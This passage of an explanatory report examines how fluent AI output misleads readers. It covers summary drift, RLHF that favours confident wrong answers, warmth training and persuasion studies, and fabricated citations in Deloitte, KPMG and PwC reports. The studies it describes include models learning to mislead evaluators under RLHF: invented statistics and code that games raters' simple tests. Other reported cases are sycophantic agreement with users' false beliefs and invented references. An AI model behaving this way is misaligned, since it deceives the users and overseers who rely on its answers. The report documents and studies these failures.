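For the simple stories, readers preferred the more faithful version. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of that version would be higher than a random rating of the easy version about 66% of the time. For the philosophical prose, the figure was 50%, so the ratings did not reflect the loss of content at all. Showing readers the source does not seem to help much if the source is too hard to follow.

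A good paraphrase can use different words, so low word overlap does not prove that a translation is wrong, but two automatic measures that do not depend only on exact word matches also favoured the faithful versions. The experiment's design has more serious limits. It used only two texts of each kind, and the researchers tested the easy and faithful versions in separate periods, so the participants may have differed in their experience of AI. Everyone saw the source, so the experiment cannot show how much difference seeing it made.

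Mao and colleagues also mention a similar earlier finding about machine translation. Users reacted strongly to translations that read badly, but were much less sensitive to fluent translations that lost part of the meaning.

### Missing and altered content

Readers who see only a summary have no direct way to notice what it leaves out. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through a version of the telephone game, in which each player repeats a message to the next. They gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash a text and told it to share the important parts with another AI agent. A fresh copy of the model then did the same with the result, and so on for 100 steps.

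One text was an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. The researchers tracked 26 details in it, including names, dates, quotations and survey percentages. After 100 steps, an average of 8.8 details remained, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. Names and places tended to survive, while supporting evidence and expressions of doubt tended to disappear. Asking the model at the end to rewrite the message for a human reader restored almost none of the lost details.

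In follow-up experiments, people read either original texts or texts that had gone through all 100 steps. They rated the relayed versions as more credible and more polished, but remembered fewer facts from them, which may be because the facts were no longer there. Readers can therefore find a text more credible after it has lost much of its evidence. Because polish and content changed together, we can't tell whether polish caused the extra trust. Few office documents are summarized 100 times, but one assistant may well condense a report that another has already condensed.

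A summary can also change the tone of its source. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) asked 70 people whether they would buy products such as headsets and radios after reading either customers' original reviews or AI summaries of them. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for readers of the originals. The paper describes people as "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 60%.

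The researchers had deliberately picked reviews whose tone changed sharply in the summary, for example from negative to positive. Such cases are rare. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) reported in an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, that only 1% to 2% of review summaries went from negative to positive. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would probably make people less keen to buy.

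The buying experiment therefore shows that people act on a summary's altered message when they have no reason to suspect it. It does not show that AI summaries generally increase sales, or that smooth writing does. In a separate test, the models hallucinated 60% of the time when asked about news. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* mistakenly reports that figure for questions about the products.

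### Subject knowledge and the means to check

Programmers have an advantage over most readers because they can often test an answer by running it. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) compared human answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with answers from the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They found incorrect information in 52% of the 517 ChatGPT answers they checked.

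Twelve programmers rated 56 pairs of answers. Each pair had one answer from ChatGPT and one from a person. The programmers could search the web and run code, and all of them tested part of at least one answer. They still failed to identify 39% of the incorrect answers. Errors were especially easy to miss when finding them required running the code in a full programming environment or reading long documentation.

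The programmers showed some judgment. They preferred the human answer 65% of the time and rated human answers 4.41 for correctness on average, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT's. When they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time, but this figure comes from only about 20 choices. ChatGPT's answers were also wrong so often that many of the preferred ones would have contained errors even if the programmers had chosen at random.

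Seven of the twelve participants said that ChatGPT's logical, thorough and easy-to-read explanations had made them believe wrong answers. These self-reports are the study's only evidence that style misled them, and people do not always know why they believed something. The researchers did not vary style on its own, and ChatGPT's answers differed from the human ones in length, tone and content.

The programmers correctly picked out ChatGPT's answer 81% of the time, often by its formal language and tidy structure, but they still missed many of its errors. Akpinar and colleagues asked readers whether an abstract was human-written, AI-edited or entirely AI-written. The readers were right in 35 of 98 cases, about what guessing would give.

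People who know a subject presumably catch more errors, but these studies provide little direct evidence of how many more. Six of the programmers blamed their mistakes on a lack of expertise, yet Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between knowing a topic and spotting wrong answers. With only twelve participants, they could easily have missed one. Wu and Aji's experts were much better than the crowd at rejecting major errors, but the questions needed no specialist knowledge, so careful reading may explain the difference.

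In medicine, the available evidence is more about attitudes toward AI than about error detection. *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026) examined how patients and physicians viewed AI advice on managing type 2 diabetes. The physicians saw some value in it for educating patients, but all of them rejected it as a clinical authority. The paper argues that patients are more exposed to a "fluency illusion" because they have few ways to tell whether well-written advice is medically sound. This interpretation is plausible, but the study did not measure the effect. A physician who distrusts AI in general may still overlook a wrong dose in a well-written answer.

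## Does training on human ratings favour style over accuracy?

Training on human ratings rewards whatever makes raters prefer an answer. Raters often cannot check the facts, so they may choose an answer for its confidence, length or warmth. In experiments with small models, this kind of training raised human approval but barely raised correctness. Rewarding correct answers directly works better for accuracy.

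### How a preference becomes a reward

Preference training usually has four steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A rater picks the better one.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers that raters pick.
4. Developers adjust the assistant's weights so that it writes answers with higher scores.

Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The reward model rates answers in place of people during training because paying someone to rate every answer would cost too much.

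A reward model commonly turns choices into scores with this formula:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Suppose someone asks when Harrow Foods, an invented company, opened its Leeds factory. The right year is 1987. Answer A is "Harrow Foods opened its Leeds factory in 1984." Answer B is "I think it was 1987, but I'm not certain." The raters don't know the date, so their ratings don't show that A is false. They pick A in 60% of comparisons, and the reward model matches those choices if it scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

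The last step can greatly enlarge this modest preference. Developers usually limit how far training can move the assistant from its earlier behaviour, using a setting called β (beta). A lower β allows more change. If training finds the best solution under that limit, the odds of A against B change as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(difference in scores / β)

Suppose the assistant originally gave answer B 70% of the time and answer A 30% of the time.

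| β | Old odds multiplied by | Share of answers that are confident and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 30% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 96% |

With β at 0.1, the assistant almost always gives the wrong date, although 40% of the raters' choices favoured the right one.

A real reward model learns from many comparisons on different subjects, and in some of them raters do recognise the more accurate answer. Raters who choose at random also do limited damage, since they bring the two answers' scores closer together without favouring either. A shared bias, such as the tendency of Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers to overlook errors in assertive answers, is worse because collecting more ratings does not average it out.

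### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens under ordinary training methods. They used two models with 7 billion weights each. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and the other wrote Python programs.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers imitated how raters check programs. Students in a pilot study had mostly used a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset.

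People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the questions, 35 experienced readers could consult the passage and had three minutes per answer. For the programs, ten students could run the code and had ten minutes per program.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after | Judgments that were wrong, before and after |
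|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. The figures for accepted wrong answers cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so they do not simply reflect a change in the number of errors. In the first case, readers' judgments of the trained model's answers were less accurate than random guessing.

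The question-answering model had always invented evidence, but its inventions became more convincing. In one answer, it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The model also became less likely to argue for one option and end up defending the other.

The programs also became harder to read, which was less expected. They had more complex structure and fewer separate functions, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One such program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests, compared with 58.3% for the version from before training. A model may therefore learn to win approval by getting past the checks that raters use, as well as through good style.

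The models were small, and the evaluators had little time. People with an hour to study the passage would presumably have caught more errors. The programming result also depends on the stand-in reward, although that reward matched the students' judgments (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as the students matched one another (0.63).

### Preferring a falsehood to "I don't know"

People sometimes prefer a false answer even when they know it is false. In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) showed American crowd workers pairs of ChatGPT responses about events too recent for the model to know about. One response contained an admission that the model might not know the answer, and the other contained a false answer. The instructions explained this difference before the workers chose which response they preferred.

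In one experiment, participants preferred the falsehood in 273 of 400 choices (68%). After each choice, they judged whether a sentence in their chosen response was true. In a second experiment without that task, they preferred the falsehood in 247 of 355 choices (70%).

The 400 choices came from only 80 people, who made five each. Participants with a bachelor's degree made most of the choices and picked the falsehood about 76% of the time, while the small groups with other levels of education mostly preferred the admission of ignorance, so the result may not hold for other raters. People also rated accuracy as more important than confidence. Some commented that admitting ignorance made them trust ChatGPT more, but a reward model trained on their choices would not take those comments into account.

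Another pair of experiments compared ordinary responses with versions that marked each statement as true, false or subjective. Participants preferred the unmarked version in 60% of choices, and many found it neater. This fell to 51% when they also had to judge a sentence afterwards. Making raters check claims might weaken their preference for neater text, but it made almost no difference to their preference for falsehoods over admissions of ignorance.

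### Training on examples of a style

Developers can also teach a model a style without ratings, by training it on examples. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained weaker models on a stronger model's answers. The weaker models copied its style but not its accuracy, likely because every example demonstrates the style but few contain any particular fact. Grammar is easier to learn than facts in pre-training for the same reason.

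Some of the assistant style is also easy to remove. Anand and colleagues calculated the average difference in internal activity between base models and their post-trained counterparts, then subtracted that difference from the post-trained models' activity as they wrote. For 8 of 11 models, the share of texts that the Pangram detector flagged as AI-written fell by 73 to 98 percentage points, and the texts still seemed relevant and coherent. This suggests that a model can lose much of its recognisable style and still write sensibly, but it is not evidence about factual accuracy.

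#### Warmth

Other changes of style do affect accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to make their tone warmer without changing the facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies, including GPT-4o itself and two versions of Llama.

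The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests of factual questions. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. After adjusting for differences between models and tests, the researchers estimated an average rise of 7.4 points. (The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is well above this average.)

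The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. Agreeing with a user's mistaken belief is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to echo what users think. For example, if a sad user said the Earth was flat, the warm model might sympathize and agree, while the original model would politely correct the mistake.

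Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. Three models trained on cold, direct versions of the same replies did about as well as the originals or better, with changes in error rates ranging from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The training process alone therefore does not explain the loss of accuracy. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but their error rate was still 7.0 points higher after adjusting for length. Their scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. A developer who ran only these standard tests could easily miss the problem.

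Instructing a model to be warm, without extra training, had smaller and less consistent effects. Commercial developers may use more careful methods than this experiment did. The researchers suggest that people often soften the truth to be kind, so a model that learns to sound kind may learn to do the same. Raters who prefer warm answers could reinforce the habit, but the experiment did not test this because it did not use ratings.

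### Training to persuade

A developer can also reward a model for changing people's minds. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a political statement, before and after chatting with a model that argued for it.

One method used a reward model to predict how much each possible reply would change the participant's opinion. At every turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. With Llama models, this made conversations 2.32 points more persuasive but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Training the same models on dialogues that had persuaded earlier participants raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points but did not clearly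 make the models more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI has not published how it trained the two versions differently, so the cause is uncertain.

The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable claims. When the researchers told the March version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. At these rates, a participant would read at least 15 true and 9 false claims in the first group, and at most about 8 true and 2 false in the second.

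The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a Llama model to invent information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but its arguments did not become significantly more persuasive.

Later experiments confirmed that people's reactions are a poor guide to accuracy. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with debaters, professional canvassers and other people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The share of false claims in a conversation correlated at only 0.05 with the participant's sense that the other side had "lied or made things up". Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. A reward model trained on these reactions would learn very little about which claims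 were true.

Persuasive text need not be inaccurate, however. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave GPT-5.6 the most persuasive instructions from the 2025 experiments and had it discuss 60 of the same political issues (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). It made about 2 claims per message, compared with an average of 0.7 in the 2025 experiments. An automatic checker rated 95.7% of its 12,681 claims as accurate. Participants who weren't warned about the chatbot still moved 12.6 points towards its position. The researchers tested only one model and picked issues on which people were relatively easy to persuade, so this was not a controlled comparison with older models. Even so, GPT-4o's large loss of accuracy seems to have been a weakness of particular models rather than a necessary result of making them persuasive.

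### Length, formatting and public rankings

Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes, which makes it vulnerable to the same biases as preference training. LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, wanted to know why the small GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and why Claude ranked lower than many users expected. In *Does style matter?* (2024), it adjusted the ranking for response length and markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold text), and the order of the models changed.

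The adjustment, known as style control, estimates how much of a model's success goes with its style. In simplified form:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + w × (style of A − style of B)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The votes determine both the strengths and w, the weight that voters give to style. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, which is a log-odds of 0.41. If A's answers are longer and the extra length accounts for 0.30 of that, the remaining 0.11 means that A would win only 53% of votes if the answers were equally long.

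LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji count and the answer's emotional tone to the style features, because recent models had become more expressive. But these adjustments cannot fully separate style from substance. LMArena warns that the analysis is observational and that a positive tone may go with better answers for other reasons. Similarly, a longer answer may win votes because it contains more useful information, and adjusting for length would then remove some credit that the model deserved.

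Style control also doesn't make voters check facts. If two answers have the same length, layout and tone, but one contains a false date that nobody notices, they are equally likely to win. A high rank after the adjustment is better evidence of what users find helpful, but it doesn't measure factual accuracy.

AI judges can have similar biases, especially when they are trained on human votes. Wen and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Singhal and colleagues with a reward model trained on upvotes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A language model trained to get high scores from it wrote longer answers of lower quality.

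### Rewarding accuracy instead

Preference training has also reduced some falsehoods. An early example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human-written demonstrations and then on ratings. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported that InstructGPT invented information in 21% of its answers on tasks such as summarising a supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This comparison does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the demonstrations.

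Wen and colleagues compared rewards more directly by repeating their training with true correctness as the reward. The models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. Since the training method was the same, the problem in the main experiment came from the imperfect reward. They could reward true correctness only because the datasets came with reliable answers and thorough tests. A business report comes with neither, so its accuracy is harder to reward.

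The design of an accuracy reward also affects how much a model writes. Suppose a long draft has 17 true claims and 3 false ones, while a short draft has 5 true claims and no false ones.

| Reward | Long draft | Short draft | Preferred draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that are true | 85% | 100% | Short |
| 1 point per true claim, minus 1 per false claim | 14 | 5 | Long |
| 1 point per true claim, minus 3 per false claim | 8 | 5 | Long |
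| 1 point per true claim, minus 5 per false claim | 2 | 5 | Short |

Rewarding only the share of claims that are true encourages a model to leave out useful details. Rewarding the number of true claims corrects this but encourages padding, because an obvious or irrelevant claim counts as much as an important one. A developer would need a separate reward for relevance, which would again depend partly on the opinion of a rater or an AI judge.

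Rewarding abstention has a similar drawback, since a cautious model sometimes declines questions it would have answered correctly, as GPT-5 did in the tests by Kalai and colleagues. Someone drafting a list of ideas may prefer a model that answers more questions even if it makes more errors, but someone filling in a tax return probably would not.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published standards that ask for more honesty about uncertainty than raters seem to reward. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The raters in the Harrow example would reverse part of this order by preferring the confident wrong date to the hedged right one. Most of Bar-Or Nirman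 and colleagues' participants also reversed part of it by choosing a falsehood over an admission of ignorance.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to express neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also rules out white lies, which people often tell to be kind.

Both companies also want their models to be warm. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the February 2025 Model Spec describes OpenAI's models as "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic has written of a "warm relationship" between Claude and its users. A model can in principle be both warm and honest, but the experiment on warmth suggests that developers have to train for both. OpenAI had this problem in 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o's personality because the model had become too sycophantic.

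In the available measurements, the models only partly meet these standards. GPT-5-mini often abstained, which fits OpenAI's ranking better than o4-mini's wrong guesses do. Claude Opus 5 sometimes answered confidently when it was unsure, which falls short of Anthropic's standard.

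## How do false claims get into finished business and research documents?

False claims seem to get into finished documents mainly because people don't open references that look right. In 2025 and 2026, journalists, researchers and a software company found invented studies, altered titles and irrelevant sources in consulting firms' reports and in thousands of research papers. Searching for the title or reading the cited page would have exposed many of these problems before publication.

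### How often people check

Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) measures how skilfully people use Claude. "Fluency" here means the user's skill, not how well a text reads. Anthropic used AI classifiers to look for 11 habits, such as specifying a format or checking a fact, in 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026.

In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced a document, code, an interactive tool or something similar. Users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal in these conversations than in others, and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning and 5.2 points less likely to notice missing context.

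These differences are only correlations, because people chose what to ask for. Someone designing a web page has fewer facts to check than someone asking about tax law, no matter how polished the result looks. Anthropic also suggests that people may question work less when it looks finished. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to see the same content as either a chat reply or a finished document.

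The classifiers also processed only the chat, so the data leave out any checks users made elsewhere, such as running the code, comparing a figure with the company's accounts or sending the draft to a colleague. People may well make these checks more often for documents and code than for quick answers, so the real difference in checking could be smaller or even reversed.

In the whole sample, users who kept refining their work with Claude were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning as those who did not. When Claude produced a document or tool, users refined more often but questioned its reasoning less often, so a lack of engagement doesn't seem to explain the drop in questioning.

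People who doubt an answer do not always check it. Analysis Group (2026), an economic consultancy, describes a review of research on consumers who receive hallucinated advice from chatbots. The review separates three things that studies often confuse: scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (using it to make a decision). A shopper could suspect that a chatbot is wrong about a product but still buy the product without checking.

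CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) reports that researchers at Northwestern University interviewed 20 people who use AI to find news. All of them preferred it to going directly to a publisher. They knew the answers were imperfect but found them convenient. They scanned the citations for names such as CNN and trusted the answer more when they saw one, often without clicking the link.

The sample was small, and these readers still turned to established news outlets for important stories. Accepting some errors is reasonable for someone who wants a quick idea of the day's news, but it is riskier for someone writing a report that others will rely on.

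### Deloitte's reports for two governments

Deloitte's Australian firm wrote a 237-page, $290,000 report, published in July 2025, to help the Australian government enforce its welfare rules. A researcher noticed that the report cited academic papers that don't exist and included a made-up quote from a federal court judgment, as Paoli (2025) recounts in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*. In a revised version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used Azure OpenAI, a service for running OpenAI's models. It maintained that the changes did not affect the findings or recommendations, but had to partially refund the government.

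The province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte's Canadian firm nearly $1.6 million for a 526-page report on health care staffing. In November 2025 the *Independent*, a local news outlet, found that the report cited made-up papers, including in its cost-effectiveness analyses, and credited real researchers with work they had not done. Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing researcher, told the outlet that one cited paper listing her as an author does not exist. She had worked with only three of its six other listed authors.

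Deloitte Canada stood by its recommendations and promised to correct a small number of citations. It denied using AI to write the report but acknowledged using it "selectively" to support some research citations.

The false references in both Deloitte reports are well documented, and Deloitte acknowledged some use of AI in each. The evidence that the reports' conclusions still hold is weaker because it comes from Deloitte. If a made-up paper was the only support for a cost estimate in the Canadian report, the estimate needs a new source even if the recommendation is sensible.

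### KPMG, PwC and Accenture

The best-known cases of 2026 come from GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text and faulty citations. It searches automatically for suspicious reports, publishes the results as a series of investigations, and invites readers to try its software. An early target of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* was a 2025 EY Canada report on fraud in loyalty schemes. GPTZero concluded that 16 of the report's 27 citations were to sources that did not exist, according to Raconteur's *AI hallucinations pose serious questions for professional services*. EY withdrew the report.

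GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding errors, so independent checks of its work are important. The company also acknowledges that its citation tool flags anything it cannot verify online, so some of its flags are false alarms.

#### KPMG, June 2026

In October 2025, KPMG published a report on how companies use "agentic AI", meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. GPTZero tried to trace the report's 45 references and judged whether the sources supported the claims. The next table combines the results of both checks.

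| Reference | Source supports the claim | Source partly supports it | Source does not support it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, in GPTZero's view | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Altered title, author or other details | 11 | 5 | 12 | 28 |
| Too vague to trace | – | – | – | 12 |

A bad reference did not always mean a false claim. GPTZero found supporting sources for 11 claims whose references had the wrong details. Only one of the five claims with accurate references had full support.

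Many of the unsupported claims described companies using AI agents that the cited sources never mentioned. For example, KPMG wrote that a Japanese railway used AI agents to recommend journeys and predict disruption, but cited a 2019 press release that does not mention AI. The source cited for a Dutch telecoms company referred to human agents. GPTZero suspects that someone asked an AI research tool for examples of agentic AI, and that the tool supplied them whether or not the sources contained any.

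That explanation is an inference, but the errors are better supported. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients* reports that the *Financial Times* verified them and that the organisations named in the disputed examples rejected the claims. KPMG removed the report from several of its websites, but by then trade publications and a major Czech newspaper had covered it, and GPTZero found ChatGPT and Gemini citing it in their answers.

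#### PwC, July 2026

GPTZero next examined four reports by PwC's Middle East firm. In one, PwC promoted "Citizen Pulse", a system for analysing citizens' feedback, and said that public bodies in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia used it. None of the cited pages showed this. The footnote for Australia, for instance, led to the home page of the government's online services.

GPTZero concluded that PwC had probably hallucinated both the product and the customers. This remains an allegation, because governments may use a product without announcing it, and PwC's Australian firm ran surveys under the same name between 2018 and 2023. GPTZero's estimate of an 84% chance that AI wrote the whole report comes from its own detector.

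The faulty footnotes are better established because the *Financial Times* verified the errors (Constantin, 2026, *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop*). In one case, PwC cited a news article for a result from its own survey of chief executives, but the article never mentioned the survey. Another footnote's web address contained the tag "utm_source=chatgpt.com", which suggests that someone copied the link from ChatGPT but doesn't show that AI wrote the surrounding text.

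Only four references across the four reports met GPTZero's definition of a hallucinated citation. Several others cited real sources that had little to do with the claim. In a report on electric vehicles, PwC supported a chart of "global megatrends" with a statement by Germany's bus and coach association, written entirely in German. According to The Decoder's *PwC has allegedly published AI generated reports containing false or fabricated sources*, PwC Middle East told the *Financial Times* that it takes accuracy seriously and was "updating a limited number of supporting citations".

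#### Accenture, November 2026

GPTZero flagged 31 citations in three papers linked to Accenture. The Tech Times headline *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) overstates the finding, because GPTZero also flags citations that give the wrong title, date or authors for a real publication. Fifteen of the 31 were among the 89 citations in an agriculture paper that Accenture produced with IE University. The other 16 were in two research papers by Accenture employees, which were not official company publications.

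The *Financial Times* examined the agriculture paper and reported that it contained factual errors and claims that the cited sources did not support. According to the agriculture paper, AI had raised the accuracy of detecting a cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador to 99.1%, but GPTZero found that the cited study was about cocoa in Africa.

Accenture blamed "human error" and said it had found "no evidence" of AI hallucinations, but declined to explain how it had reached this conclusion. It promised to correct and republish the paper. IE University said its authors were reviewing their sources and would fix any confirmed errors.

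Accenture may be right about the cause, since people also misread studies and ordinary citation software can get details wrong. Whatever the cause, a client cannot learn how well the technology works in Colombia from a study of African cocoa.

### References that nobody opened

Checking the cited sources would have revealed errors in all of these reports. A search for the invented papers in Deloitte's Canadian report would have failed to find them, and anyone who opened the railway's press release would have seen that it was not about AI. Most likely, nobody checked the faulty references before publication, although outsiders cannot see the firms' internal reviews.

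An editor reading only the report would have had little reason to suspect the claims, because each had a numbered note naming a recognisable company, journal or government body. Trusting those names without checking the sources is the same shortcut the news readers took when they saw CNN's name and did not click.

These cases cannot show what share of consulting reports contain false claims, because GPTZero looks for reports with suspicious references and the press covers the worst examples. Accurate reports and reports with undetected errors don't make the news. The cases also can't show whether such errors are more common than they were before chatbots, because nobody appears to have searched older reports in the same way.

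GPTZero's evidence of AI use can also include true claims. According to eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports*, GPTZero researcher Paul Esau pointed out that PwC had cited three sources within two pages for the claim that human error causes 90% of traffic accidents. Esau thought no human would do this but accepted that the claim "isn't fake".

### Invented references in research papers

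Research papers are easier to check than business reports, because a program can look up every reference in a database of publications. Several teams have done this on a large scale.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked every paper from three leading language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 cited at least one work that does not exist, and half of these papers were from the most recent conference. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, sampled more than 4,000 publications from five large publishers for *Nature*. They manually checked the 100 that an AI tool had rated most suspicious. In 65, at least one cited publication appeared not to exist. In 22, the references were genuine, and the other 13 were unclear.

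Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for *The Lancet*. They found invented references in about one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest estimate, based on 111 million references in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and three collections of preprints, which are papers shared before peer review. It estimates that these collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

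| Audit | What it covered | Estimated share with invented references |
|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | Three language-technology conferences | 0.3% of papers in 2024, 2.6% in 2025 |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers | About 1.6% of publications in 2025 |
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical papers | 0.04% of papers in 2023, 0.22% in 2025, 0.36% in early 2026 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Four research collections | 0.21% to 1.91% of references in August 2025 |

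The last row counts references and the others count papers, but the audits' results differ even when the units match. In PubMed Central, Topaz and colleagues found about one invented reference per 24,000 checked over the whole period, while Zhao and colleagues estimated about one in 370 for August 2025.

The studies' different methods probably explain much of the gap. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed identification number, which excluded 23% of all the references. Invented papers are less likely to have such a number, so the audit may have missed many of them. Zhao and colleagues identified references whose titles they could not find in any database or on Google Scholar. Some real references also fail this test, so they counted only the increase over the rate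 before ChatGPT. This estimates the total number of fake references without proving that any particular one is fake.

Errors can also enter when people retell these numbers. One paper in 277 is about 36 in 10,000, but Raconteur puts *The Lancet*'s figure at 56.9 in 10,000.

#### Why the fakes get through

Invented references often combine parts of real ones. Naddaf and Quill show one that an AI model generated for a 2025 study. It listed researchers who had published together, a title made of words from their real papers, and a real journal with a plausible volume and page range. Its DOI, the permanent code that identifies a publication, began like the journal's real DOIs but did not lead to anything.

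In a 2025 study, researchers asked GPT-4o to write six literature reviews on mental health. Nearly 20% of the 176 references were invented, and 45% of the real ones contained errors. A spot check can easily miss the invented references. If 20% are invented, an author who checks three at random has about a 51% chance of picking only real ones (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Zhao and colleagues found that most affected papers had only a few bad references. On arXiv, a large preprint site, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references were untraceable rose by 3.6 percentage points over the study period, while the share in which at least half were untraceable rose by only 0.1 points. This pattern is more consistent with authors accepting some of an AI model's suggestions unchecked than with a small number of entirely fake papers. Fields where authors seemed to use more AI also had more hallucinated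 references (correlation 0.44), though this does not prove that AI caused any particular error.

Authors who try to be careful can also make such mistakes. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, found that a paper in a dental journal had cited a garbled version of one of his preprints. The paper's co-author Brett Duane said that the team had used ChatGPT to find possible references and had verified them independently, but that a corrupted one got in during drafting. The journal corrected the reference in March 2026. Duane said the paper's conclusions did not depend on it.

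### What publishers have done

In May 2026, arXiv announced one of the strictest rules. It will ban authors for a year if their paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check an AI model's output, such as a hallucinated reference or a chatbot's comments left in the text. After the ban, arXiv will post their papers only if another venue has accepted them first, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Authors may still use AI for drafting, editing or analysis.

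Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. Zhao and colleagues' data give this doubt some support. ArXiv's moderators already rejected papers with invented references more often than others, but an estimated 78.8% of nonexistent references still got through. In a sample of biology preprints that journals later published, 85.3% of the untraceable references remained in the published versions.

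Journals and conferences have adopted different policies. Naddaf and Quill report several:

- Springer Nature withdraws submissions that contain hallucinated references.
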